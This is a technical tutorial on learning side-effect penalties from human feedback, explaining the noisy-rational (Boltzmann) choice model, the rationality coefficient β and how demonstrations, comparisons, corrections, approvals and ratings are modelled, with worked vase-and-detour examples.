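# Modelling human rationality separately for each type of feedback when learning side-effect penalties

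## What is to be learned, and what the rationality coefficient means

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent infers its objective from human behaviour, instead of having a designer specify it in full. The objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to every course of action, and the agent looks for the course with the highest number. Designers usually know part of this function well. For example, a delivery robot should reach its destination quickly. They mostly leave out harms they did not think of, such as scratched walls and broken crockery, which researchers call negative side effects. One way to prevent these is to learn a penalty from people, who can show the robot a better path, correct it, compare two of its paths, approve or reject an action, or switch it off.

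People make mistakes in all of these activities, so a learner needs a model of how often their choices depart from what they value. The most common model uses a single number for this, the rationality coefficient β. The larger β is, the more one piece of feedback shifts the learned penalty.

### Why an incomplete reward causes damage

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no value to everything else, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a great deal of damage. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can add a negative reward for breaking it, but Amodei and colleagues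 doubt that anyone can do the same for every electrical socket, wall and piece of furniture the robot might harm.

More testing can prevent only some side effects. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that side effects are hard to foresee, that systems are often used in settings that differ from those they were tested in, and that users differ in what they mind. One of their cases is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

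To limit side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state. An agent with that penalty would also resist changes that other people make or that happen on their own. Moreover, people welcome some side effects, and no general measure of change can separate those from the harmful ones, so the agent has to learn the difference from people. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even the designer's reward function as only an observation about what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer was picturing an empty corridor, a reward function that doesn't mention vases is poor evidence that vases are worthless.

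### The penalty and the vase

The usual remedy keeps the reward that the designer already has and adds a second term to it. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, write the sum as

R = θ₁·R_T + θ₂·R_N

where R_T is the task reward, R_N is the learned penalty function for side effects, and the weights θ₁ and θ₂ set the priority of each. They assume that the robot's model contains everything it needs for the task and lacks only details that are unrelated to it. Under that assumption there is a practical case for leaving R_T alone. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that redesigning the whole reward may worsen performance on the task or bring in new risks, and that the new version then needs exhaustive evaluation, whereas an added penalty makes use of a model that already works. They recommend this for harms that are undesirable but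 not safety-critical.

For example, suppose a robot gains 20 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A 4-step shortcut breaks a vase, while a detour avoids it but takes d = 2 extra steps. On the task reward alone, the shortcut is worth 20 − 4 = 16 and the detour 20 − 6 = 14, so the robot breaks the vase. Now suppose the owner considers a broken vase as bad as 6 extra steps. With this side-effect penalty, w = 6, the shortcut is worth only 16 − 6 = 10, so the robot should take the detour. If it acts on the task reward alone, the owner loses 14 − 10 = 4, which is the regret. The value of the goal and the 4 common steps cancel, so the choice depends only on w − d. The robot should take the detour if the penalty exceeds the number of extra steps.

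The weights θ₁ and θ₂ are both fixed at 1, as they are in all of Anand and Saisubramanian's experiments. Doubling θ₂ has the same effect as doubling w, so a learner that has to find w gains nothing from a free θ₂. Anand and Saisubramanian minimise costs, so their penalties are positive: 0 for no harm, 5 for mild harm (a vase broken on carpet) and 10 for severe harm (a vase broken on a hard floor), against a cost of 1 per move. In the reward notation the same penalties have a minus sign, so R_N = −w when the vase breaks and 0 otherwise.

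A weighted sum requires an exchange rate between vases and steps, and Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that such trade-offs are difficult when the task and the harm have different units. They describe an alternative in which the agent puts the task first, then reduces side effects as far as it can within a slack, a maximum loss on the task that someone fixes beforehand. If sparing a vase takes two extra steps, a robot with a slack of 2 takes the detour, but with a slack of 1 it breaks the vase, however valuable the vase is. The researchers therefore consider the scheme unsuitable for safety-critical harms. The weighted sum has the advantage that human choices provide information about the exchange rate. Someone who walks two extra steps to spare a vase values it at two steps or more, unless the choice was a mistake.

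### The noisy-rational choice model

The model that allows for slips treats a person as choosing from a set of options, with better options more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used it to bring demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, switch-offs and several other kinds of feedback under one formula. The probability that the person picks option c, if the true penalty is w, is

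P(c | w) = exp(β·r_w(c)) / Σ exp(β·r_w(c′))

where r_w(c) is the reward, under penalty w, of the robot behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. (What the options are, and which behaviour each stands for, depends on the type of feedback.) The names vary: noisy-rational choice, Boltzmann rationality, reward-rational choice. Jeon and colleagues note that the same model is widespread in psychology and economics, and it remains the standard one in reward learning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) has the same formula, with β at zero or above.

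With two options the formula shrinks. Dividing top and bottom by the detour's term leaves only the difference between the two rewards:

P(detour | w) = σ(β(w − d)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For w = 6 and d = 2, the difference w − d is 4. A person with β = 1 takes the detour with probability σ(4) = 0.982 and breaks the vase about once in 56 choices. A person with β = 0.25 takes the detour with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and breaks the vase more than one time in four.

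For a given β, a person makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, so β is not an accuracy rate. The person with β = 1 chooses correctly 98% of the time when the detour adds 2 steps, but only 73% of the time when it adds 5, because the two paths then differ in value by only one unit. At d = 6 the options are equally good, and the probability of a detour is one half for any β. If one plots this probability against d, the curve crosses one half at d = w, the penalty, and its steepness there reflects β.

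The meaning of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Because β multiplies reward, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In the vase case, the step cost of 1 fixes the scale. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead treats each reward function in its grid worlds as a vector and scales it to length one. A β of 1 therefore implies different things about people in the two settings, which is a reason to distrust default values reused across tasks.

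Notation is a smaller source of confusion. Ghosal and colleagues mention that some authors write α for the coefficient and others use its inverse, 1/β, in which case larger values mean more mistakes. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) calls β the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. From here on, β multiplies the reward, and larger values mean fewer mistakes. A temperature of 4 in another paper is β = 0.25 in this notation.

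### Where the exponential comes from

Many formulas would make better options more likely, so the choice of an exponential needs a justification. Jeon and colleagues derive it from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. The principle of maximum entropy is to use the most spread-out distribution over options with that average, as measured by the entropy −Σ p(c)·ln p(c), because any other distribution would assume a pattern for which there is no evidence.

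So the task is to maximise entropy under two constraints: the probabilities sum to 1, and the average reward Σ p(c)·r(c) equals the best available reward minus ε. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, −λ for the sum and β for the average reward. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives

−ln p(c) − 1 − λ + β·r(c) = 0

and hence p(c) is proportional to exp(β·r(c)), which is the choice model. The coefficient β is the multiplier on the reward constraint, and its value follows from ε. The average reward increases with β (its derivative is the variance of the reward across the person's choices, which is positive unless all options are equally good), so each ε corresponds to exactly one β. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

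In the vase case, a person who breaks the vase loses 4, so the shortfall is ε = 4·(1 − σ(4β)). Solving for the coefficient gives β = ¼·ln((4 − ε)/ε).

| β | Probability of the detour (w = 6, d = 2) | Average shortfall ε |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.018 | 3.93 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.07 |

At β = 0 reward has no influence, so the person picks at random. As β goes to ∞, the person always takes the better path and the shortfall goes to 0. Negative values mean the person tends to choose the worse option, and as β goes to −∞ the person always breaks the vase, with the largest possible shortfall of 4. (Jeon and colleagues print this maximum as the smallest reward minus the largest, which would make it negative; the terms should be swapped.) Negative values seldom come up in practice. Baur and colleagues require β to be positive, and *Learning the Preferences of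 a Learning Agent* (2026) restricts it to 0 or more.

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the model adds no further assumptions about the person's choices. That is right for a single set of options, but it is less clear once a modeller uses the same β in different situations, because a constant shortfall and a constant β are then different assumptions. A person who falls short by 0.5 on average has β = 0.49 when the detour adds 2 steps. When it adds 5, the two paths differ by 1, so a shortfall of 0.5 means choosing at random, and β is 0. Treating β as a fixed trait of a person is therefore an extra hypothesis, which is convenient but could turn out to be wrong when tested against data.

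The derivation also doesn't explain why a person falls short. The coefficient β combines the effects of haste, a clumsy joystick and indifference in a single number. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes a related point: Boltzmann rationality models an inability to optimise the true reward, not learning or exploration. A constant β therefore doesn't fit an owner who is still finding out how much she minds a broken vase. For such people, the paper adds a separate assumption that their own estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time.

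### From choices to a penalty

The choice model runs from a penalty to a probability of feedback. Learning runs the other way, by Bayes' rule:

P(w | c) ∝ P(c | w) · P(w)

The prior P(w) describes the agent's beliefs before the feedback, the likelihood P(c | w) comes from the choice model, and the posterior P(w | c) describes the beliefs afterwards. Suppose the robot starts with three candidates, w = 0, 6 or 12, each with probability one third. The owner, whose β is 1, takes the detour when it adds 2 steps. On another day it adds 8 steps, and the owner goes straight through the vase.

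| Feedback so far | w = 0 | w = 6 | w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Detour at d = 2 (β = 1) | 0.057 | 0.467 | 0.476 |
| Then shortcut at d = 8 (β = 1) | 0.119 | 0.863 | 0.018 |
| The same two choices, β = 0.25 | 0.321 | 0.439 | 0.240 |

The first choice nearly rules out a worthless vase, but it can't distinguish a penalty of 6 from one of 12, since an owner with either penalty would almost surely walk two extra steps. The posterior average penalty is then 8.5. Rewards are linear in w, so a robot that maximises expected reward needs only this average, and it would walk 8 extra steps to avoid breaking a vase whose penalty is 6. The second choice lowers the average to 5.4, so the robot would no longer take that detour.

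The last row shows the same two choices made by an owner with β = 0.25. The correct penalty is still the most probable, but only narrowly, because a careless person's choices are weaker evidence. At β = 0, each choice would be equally likely under every penalty, so the posterior would equal the prior. A negative β would reverse the evidence, so a detour would favour a low penalty for breaking the vase.

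At the other extreme, Jeon and colleagues show that an infinite β turns feedback into hard constraints. A detour at d = 2 then means that w is at least 2, and the prior keeps its shape over the remaining values. Early work on learning from demonstrations often used such constraints, but they are brittle. If an owner once takes a detour of 4 steps and once refuses a detour of 2, no penalty satisfies both constraints. With a finite β, the learner treats one of the two choices as a probable mistake.

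With three candidates, the arithmetic can be done by hand. Ghosal and colleagues did the same sum exactly over 1,000 candidate reward functions. For rewards with many parameters, the sum is usually intractable, so Baur and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the posterior.

### Why β should differ by type of feedback

The model allows a person to be more careful in some tasks than in others, but researchers have often assumed equal care in all of them. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or gave it one fixed and often heuristic value for all types of feedback. They object that the types differ in difficulty. Demonstrating a good path takes the same judgement as picking the better of two recorded paths, plus planning and a steady hand.

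Their user study built that contrast into the interface. Seven people gave feedback on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, with the value of each colour on the screen. To give a demonstration, they steered a marker with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept moving in its last direction whenever they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had unlimited time, a drawing of both paths, and a count of each path's steps on each colour. They answered the comparisons close to optimally. This is good evidence that an interface can change how noisy a person's feedback is. It is weak evidence that demonstrations are noisier in general, because the researchers made the steering hard on purpose, and everyone gave all 25 demonstrations before the first comparison, so practice may account for part of the difference. Ghosal and colleagues expect demonstrations to be easier or harder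 depending on the task and the interface.

Another reason to expect rationality to differ between types of feedback, even without awkward controls, is that some errors affect only one type. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of a person who misjudges how the robot's moves will turn out. That error spoils a demonstration, which requires planning ahead, but doesn't affect a comparison of two finished paths.

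Suppose the vase's owner has β = 0.25 when steering the robot under time pressure and β = 1 when comparing two recordings. In a comparison, the owner is 8.2 times as likely to choose the recording with the detour if the vase is worth 6 as if it is worth nothing (0.982 against 0.119). When steering, the owner is only 1.9 times as likely to take the detour (0.731 against 0.378), since they may have missed the vase by luck. A learner that uses one β for both types of feedback must misread at least one of them, and the size of the error in the penalty depends on which one it misreads.

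Using one value of β per feedback type is itself a compromise. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that β is still typically a fixed constant when language models are trained on human preference data, and argue that it should vary from one comparison to the next. In their method, a language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias shaped a given answer, and β falls towards 0 as that estimate rises. They cite research finding that people are more prone to such biases in some conditions, such as under time pressure, which fits the case for separate values by type. However, their method needs a working bias detector and a small labelled set to calibrate it, while a robot with a handful of corrections and one switch-off from its owner has barely enough data for one value per type.

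## Writing demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and approvals as noisy choices

The owner's choice between a detour and a shortcut fits the noisy-rational formula directly, because both are paths and each path has a reward. A shove against the robot's arm or a shouted "no" has no reward of its own, so before applying the formula, a modeller has to decide what the person was choosing between and what each option means for the robot's behaviour.

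### The recipe

Jeon and colleagues turned these decisions into a procedure that covers many types of feedback. The modeller first names the choice set C, the options open to the person. The next step is the grounding ψ, a function that maps each option to a path of the robot (a trajectory, in their terms) or to a probability distribution over paths. The noisy-rational model then applies to the rewards of those paths:

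P(c | w) = exp(β·E[r_w(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β·E[r_w(ψ(c′))])

The average E matters only when one option stands for several possible paths. Otherwise, the formula reduces to the one from the previous section.

Choice sets can be explicit or implicit. In a comparison, the robot shows the person both options. In a demonstration, nobody lists the alternatives, and the modeller assumes that the person considered every possible path. Implicit sets let the person search a space far too large to display, but the modeller never observes the set and may get it wrong.

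The recipe also offers a way to model types of feedback that nobody has tried yet. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "credit assignment", in which a person marks the best stretch of k steps within a longer path. The choice set contains every stretch of that length in the path, each stretch maps to itself, and the formula gives the likelihood of the person's choice.

### Comparisons

Comparisons are the simplest case. The choice set contains the two paths on the screen, and each path stands for itself, so

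P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp(β·r(ξ₁)) / (exp(β·r(ξ₁)) + exp(β·r(ξ₂))) = σ(β·(r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model. For the detour and the shortcut it gives σ(β(w − d)), as before.

A comparison depends only on the difference in reward between the two paths, so it gives no information about anything they have in common. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains a rug, where the unknown reward has three weights: one for staying off the rug, one for keeping it clean and one for reaching the goal. If both paths end at the goal and only one crosses the rug, the person's answer cuts the space of possible rewards in half along the rug weight but leaves the value of the goal as uncertain as before. In the vase case, if the vase breaks in both recordings, w cancels and the owner's answer depends only on the number of steps, so the robot learns nothing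 about the penalty, however careful the owner is.

### Demonstrations

A person who steers the robot to the goal could have steered it along any path. Jeon and colleagues therefore put every possible path into the choice set:

P(ξ_D) = exp(β·r(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β·r(ξ)), with the sum over all paths ξ

Unlike the comparison, a demonstration on the grid with the rug also gives evidence that the goal is worth reaching, because some of the alternatives never reach it.

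The number of alternatives affects how strongly a detour counts as evidence. Suppose there are three equally long ways round the vase instead of one. The probability that the owner takes one of the three is σ(β(w − d) + ln 3), since three equal terms replace one in the sum. For an owner with β = 0.25 and d = 2, this is 0.891 if w = 6 and 0.645 if w = 0, compared with 0.731 and 0.378 for a single way round. A detour is now more likely under both penalties, but it favours w = 6 by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9, because even someone who steered at random would usually miss the vase.

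The alternative is to model a demonstration as a series of choices among actions. At each place s, the person picks an action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), with the sum over all actions b

and the likelihood of the whole demonstration is the product over its steps. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then carrying on to the end. Ghosal and colleagues use the "soft" version of this value, which takes into account that the person's later choices will be noisy as well. Without discounting of later rewards, it is

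Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], where V(s) = (1/β)·ln Σ exp(β·Q(s, b))

and s′ is the place where the action leads. (Ghosal and colleagues print an equivalent expression for V, but without the factor 1/β on the noise term, which is correct only for β = 1.)

When each action has only one possible outcome, the step-by-step model and the model over whole paths agree exactly. Gleave and Toyer (2022) prove this in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each step contributes a factor exp(β(Q − V)), where Q is the step's reward plus the V of the next place. Multiplying the factors along a path cancels each V after the first, leaving exp(β × total reward) divided by a constant that depends only on the starting place.

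This agreement depends on the soft values. Baur and colleagues use the optimal value instead, meaning the reward that the person would get by making no further mistakes. Suppose that, after turning off to avoid the vase, the owner reaches a second junction, where it is possible to cut back through the vase and reach the goal in 5 steps, for a reward of 20 − 5 − 6 = 9. With β = 0.25, the models give these probabilities:

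| Path (w = 6) | Reward | Whole paths, or steps with soft Q | Steps with optimal Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 10 | 0.222 | 0.269 |
| Detour | 14 | 0.604 | 0.568 |
| Turn off, then cut back through the vase | 9 | 0.173 | 0.163 |

The soft value of the second junction is 15.0, more than any path from there is worth, because the soft model adds a bonus for having several options. The gap between the columns is small here, but it means that the same β describes slightly different behavior in the two models, so an estimate of β from one doesn't transfer exactly to the other.

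### Demonstrations when outcomes are random

When a path depends partly on chance, the two models of demonstrations can contradict each other. Ghosal and colleagues explain in a footnote that a person then can't choose the complete path in advance and instead acts on what has happened so far. They therefore model demonstrations step by step.

Suppose the shortcut leads past the vase instead of through it, and the robot knocks the vase over half the time. If w = 6, the shortcut is worth 16 if the vase stays upright and 10 if it falls, so 13 on average, and the detour is worth 14. In the step-by-step model, an owner with β = 1 compares 13 with 14 and takes the shortcut with probability 0.269. To use the path model here, a modeller would multiply the weight of each path by the probability of its random events. The shortcut then has weight ½·exp(16) with the vase upright and ½·exp(10) with it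 knocked over, and the detour has weight exp(14). This gives a probability of 0.79 to taking the shortcut and leaving the vase upright, but the true probability can't exceed 0.5, because the robot knocks the vase over on half of all shortcuts.

Now suppose the robot sees the owner take the shortcut, and the vase survives. Starting from equal probabilities for the three penalties, the posteriors are:

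| Model of the demonstration (β = 1) | w = 0 | w = 6 | w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.754 | 0.230 | 0.015 |
| Whole paths | 0.219 | 0.390 | 0.391 |

With the step-by-step model, the robot reasonably concludes that someone who risks the vase probably doesn't care much about it. With the path model, it concludes the opposite. The more valuable the vase, the more probability that model gives to the outcome in which it survives, as though the owner could choose that outcome.

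Gleave and Toyer describe this as a fixed "log cost" for luck, which a high enough reward can always outweigh. In their example, a person chooses between a safe route and a shortcut that gives a reward of 1 half the time and −100 the other half. Under the path model, a person who discounts later rewards heavily enough prefers the shortcut, although the safe route is better on average at every discount rate. They conclude that the path model is sound only where outcomes are certain. It remains popular because the step-by-step model requires computing new Q-values for every candidate reward. Several methods that scale to complex control tasks avoid this work by assuming that outcomes are certain.

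### Corrections

A person can also push a robot while it is moving. Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be all the displacements that the person could have applied to the robot's current position. Each displacement has to stand for a complete path, so the grounding must fill in how the rest of the motion changes. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, spread the push along the planned path:

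ξ_h = ξ_r + μ·A⁻¹·U_h

Here ξ_r is the robot's plan and ξ_h is the path the person is assumed to want. U_h is a list that contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros elsewhere, and μ sets the size of the change. The matrix A defines the distance between two paths. Losey and colleagues base this distance on velocity, so pushing one point also moves its neighbours. For example, if a path has five points with fixed ends and someone pushes the middle point one unit sideways, the points on either side of it move by half a unit. If the distance depended only on how far apart corresponding points are, the push would move a single point and leave a spike in the path.

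They then treat the new path as a noisy choice, with a penalty for effort:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r) ∝ exp(R(ξ_h) − λ·‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

where R is the reward of the path and λ says how much the person dislikes pushing. With this term, the model can explain a gentle push by the person's reluctance to push hard, not only by mild preferences.

Suppose the owner of a robot heading for the vase has four options, ignoring the effort term. No push leaves the robot on the shortcut, a light push adds one step and still breaks the vase, a firm push adds two steps and avoids it, and a hard push adds four steps and also avoids it. An owner with β = 1 gives the firm push with probability 0.862 if w = 6 and 0.089 if w = 0, a ratio of 9.7. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses a simpler model that compares only the corrected path with the original, which gives a ratio of 8.2.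 The firm push is slightly stronger evidence in the four-way model because an owner who didn't care about the vase would have had two better options, the light push and no push.

The four-way version can also mislead. Suppose the owner moves the path clear of the vase with two light pushes, one after the other, which together amount to a firm push. Evaluated alone, the first push lengthens the path but still breaks the vase, and such a push is 42 times as probable if the vase is worthless as it is if w = 6. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this problem with a likelihood for the whole sequence of corrections, on the grounds that they may contain more information together than one at a time.

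A robot arm has to learn within fractions of a second, and the sum over all possible pushes is too slow for that. Losey and colleagues approximate it, after which the logarithm of the likelihood is just R(ξ_h) − R(ξ_r) minus the effort term. The effort term doesn't depend on the unknown weights, so it drops out, and learning reduces to one line:

new weights = old weights + α·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

where Φ counts the features of a path, such as whether the vase breaks, and α is a step size. A push that saves the vase raises the estimate of w by α. There is no β in this rule. If one multiplied the reward by β in the model, the effect would be to multiply α by β, so anyone who picks a step size for corrections is also picking a rationality level.

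In the exact model, σ(β(w − d)) flattens out once w is well above d, so after a few pushes of the same kind another push changes w very little, whereas the approximate rule raises w by the same amount every time. In practice, the robot plans a new path after each push, and the owner has no reason to keep pushing once the robot goes round the vase.

People also change things they didn't mean to change. Losey and colleagues describe a person who pushes a robot arm closer to the table and accidentally tilts the coffee cup it is carrying. They assume that the person means to correct one feature with each push, so they find the feature that changed most and update only its weight. Lowering β would be cruder, since it would also weaken the evidence about the feature the person did mean to correct.

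### Approvals

In the simplest form of feedback, a person watches the robot act and either approves (+1) or disapproves (−1). One reading treats these options as labels. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes a method called Advise, in which approval means that the action was right, disapproval means that it was wrong, and the person gives the correct label with a fixed probability. In tests with synthetic feedback, Advise outperformed methods that didn't allow for mistakes. However, its error rate doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If someone is right 90% of the time when the detour adds two steps, Advise predicts that they will also be right 90% of the time when it adds five. The noisy-rational model gives β = 0.55 from the first choice and predicts that they will be right only 63% of the time in the second.

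Jeon and colleagues instead ground the two options in a contrast. Approval stands for what the robot did, ξ_R, and disapproval stands for what the person expected it to do, ξ_expected, which may never have happened:

P(disapproval) = exp(β·r(ξ_expected)) / (exp(β·r(ξ_expected)) + exp(β·r(ξ_R)))

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut through the vase when the owner expected the detour. The expected path is worth 16 − d and the actual one 16 − w, so

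P(disapproval) = exp(β(16 − d)) / (exp(β(16 − d)) + exp(β(16 − w))) = σ(β(w − d))

This is the same formula as for a comparison in which the owner picks the detour. The two kinds of feedback would be interchangeable if β were equal, but there is no reason why it should be. A "no" called out across the room is probably less considered than a choice between two recordings. For example, suppose β is 1 for comparisons and 0.25 for approvals, with d = 2 and the same three candidate penalties as before:

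| Feedback | w = 0 | w = 6 | w = 12 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the detour in a comparison (β = 1) | 0.057 | 0.467 | 0.476 | 8.5 |
| Disapproves of the shortcut (β = 0.25) | 0.186 | 0.360 | 0.455 | 7.6 |

The probability that the vase is worthless is more than three times as high after the disapproval as after the comparison, although the owner expressed the same preference in both cases.

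### Approval depends on what the robot usually does

The contrast with expectations has some experimental support. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed examples. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). Each dog followed its usual behaviour for two rounds, then behaved like the alright dog in the third.

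The first step of the third round was therefore identical for everyone. Participants who had trained the bad dog gave that step 9.8 on average, those with the alright dog −18.3, and those with the good dog −10.8. The bad-dog group's average was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The same action earned mild praise when it was an improvement and criticism otherwise. The bad-dog group's positive average only just passed a one-sided test (p < 0.05), so the evidence that the groups differed is stronger than the evidence that people praise imperfect improvements.

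The feedback on the alright dog fits the contrast model less neatly. The dog did exactly what it had done twice before. If participants expected it to do so again, the model predicts that approval and disapproval are equally likely, yet the feedback was clearly negative. Perhaps people expect a dog to improve after two rounds of training, or compare its route with the best one as well as with its earlier ones. In either case, a modeller can't simply set ξ_expected to the robot's previous behaviour.

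MacGlashan and colleagues propose modelling feedback with the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent currently does in that situation. Suppose the robot breaks the vase a fraction p of the time and otherwise takes the two-step detour. With w = 6, its average reward is 14 − 4p, so the detour has an advantage of 4p. If the owner's approval follows this advantage with β = 1, approval becomes less informative as the robot improves. The owner approves of a detour with probability 0.98 when the robot always breaks the vase, 0.73 when it does so a quarter of the time, and 0.5 when it never does.

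The sign can change as well. A detour with four extra steps is worth 12. For a robot that usually breaks the vase, that is an improvement of 2, so the owner approves with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Once the robot has learned the two-step detour, the longer one is 2 worse than usual, and the probability of approval drops to 0.12. If the learner treats both reactions as labels on the action, the owner seems to have changed their mind. If it instead compares the action with the robot's usual behaviour at the time, the approval is evidence that w exceeds 4, while the disapproval contains no information about w because both paths spare the vase.

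Approvals also arrive late. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more choices before the person reacted. Their algorithm, COACH, assigns each reaction to what happened a fixed number of steps earlier. It uses feedback to adjust the robot's behaviour directly, without inferring a reward, but a learner that does infer one must also work out which action the person meant.

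### Ratings

A person who gives a path a score from 1 to K is choosing among K options, but a score of 3 doesn't stand for any path. Baur and colleagues therefore leave the recipe and use the ordered logit model, a standard tool in statistics for ordered categories. The person has an impression of the path's quality, which is its reward plus random noise. A series of cutpoints ψ₁ < ψ₂ < … divides the scale of quality into K intervals, and the score is the interval into which the impression falls. (These ψ's are numbers, unrelated to the grounding function.) The probability of score k is

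P(k | ξ) = σ(ψ_k − R(ξ)) − σ(ψ_{k−1} − R(ξ))

with ψ₀ = −∞ and ψ_K = +∞. Suppose the owner rates the shortcut as bad, middling or good, with cutpoints at 11 and 13. If w = 6, the shortcut is worth 10, and the probabilities are 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05. If w = 0, it is worth 16, and the owner calls it good 95% of the time.

Baur and colleagues include no β in this formula, which is equivalent to setting β to 1 for ratings. Replacing ψ_k − R with β(ψ_k − R) and ψ_{k−1} − R with β(ψ_{k−1} − R) allows a separate value. With only two scores, there is a single cutpoint, and the probability of the higher score is σ(β(R − ψ₁)). This is the approval model with the reward of the expected path as the cutpoint.

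The cutpoints are also unknown, and the robot can confuse their effect on the ratings with that of the penalty. A strict rater who calls the shortcut middling may value the vase less than a lenient rater who gives the same score. Unlike a comparison, which depends on the difference in reward between two paths, a rating depends on the absolute reward of one path. If the owner also rates the detour, whose reward is 14 for any value of w, the robot gets some evidence of where the cutpoints lie.

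*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) treats ratings more simply. The researchers train a model to predict the score itself and minimise the squared error, which treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. This does no harm in their experiments, because they generate the scores by computer at equal intervals. Baur and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to space their scores evenly.

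### Language, proxy rewards and the state of the world

Jeon and colleagues apply the same recipe to several less obvious sources of feedback, three of which matter for side effects. If the owner says "mind the vase", the choice set is everything the owner might have said, and the sentence stands for all paths that spare the vase, each equally likely. Including the sentences the owner didn't say lets the robot rule out overly literal readings. Standing still also spares the vase, but an owner who wanted that would have said "stop". A proxy reward is a reward function that a designer writes for particular training environments. It stands for the behaviour it produces there, as in the work of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The state of the world is also evidence. If a vase has stood undamaged in a busy corridor for a year, people must have been walking round it. The choice set is then every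 state the robot might have found the corridor in, and each state stands for the human paths that could have led to it. Switching off the robot also fits the recipe but needs a closer look because it ends the path early.

### What happens as β goes to infinity

In the previous section, an infinite β turned a detour at d = 2 into the hard constraint w ≥ 2. To see how this comes about, divide the top and bottom of the noisy-rational formula by the term for the chosen option:

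P(c) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(β·(r(c′) − r(c)))), with the sum over all options c′ other than c

As β grows, each term in the sum goes to 0 if c′ is worse than c and to infinity if c′ is better. So the likelihood of a candidate penalty goes to 1 if c is the only best option under that penalty and to 0 if any other option beats it. If c ties with others for first place, so that k options share it, the likelihood goes to 1/k. For rewards that are linear in their weights, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* shows that demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switch-offs all reduce to linear inequalities on the weights. In the vase case they become bounds on w:

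| Feedback, taken as free of mistakes | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Picks a detour of d extra steps in a comparison | w ≥ d |
| Demonstrates the shortest detour, with d extra steps | w ≥ d |
| Gives the firm push, which adds two steps | w ≥ 2 |
| Disapproves of the shortcut, having expected the detour | w ≥ d |
| Approves of the shortcut, having expected the detour | w ≤ d |
| Rates the shortcut middling, with cutpoints at 11 and 13 | 3 ≤ w ≤ 5 |

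The demonstration gives one inequality for each alternative path, but only the comparison with the shortcut restricts w, because the other paths either avoid the vase but take more steps or break it without saving any.

The rating gives a bound on both sides, which the other types do not, but only if the cutpoints are known.

Hard constraints make sense if the feedback contains no errors. Metz and colleagues assume β = ∞ in their baseline experiments, where a program generates the feedback from a known reward. They add noise in later experiments and recommend studies with people to find realistic values of β for each type of feedback.

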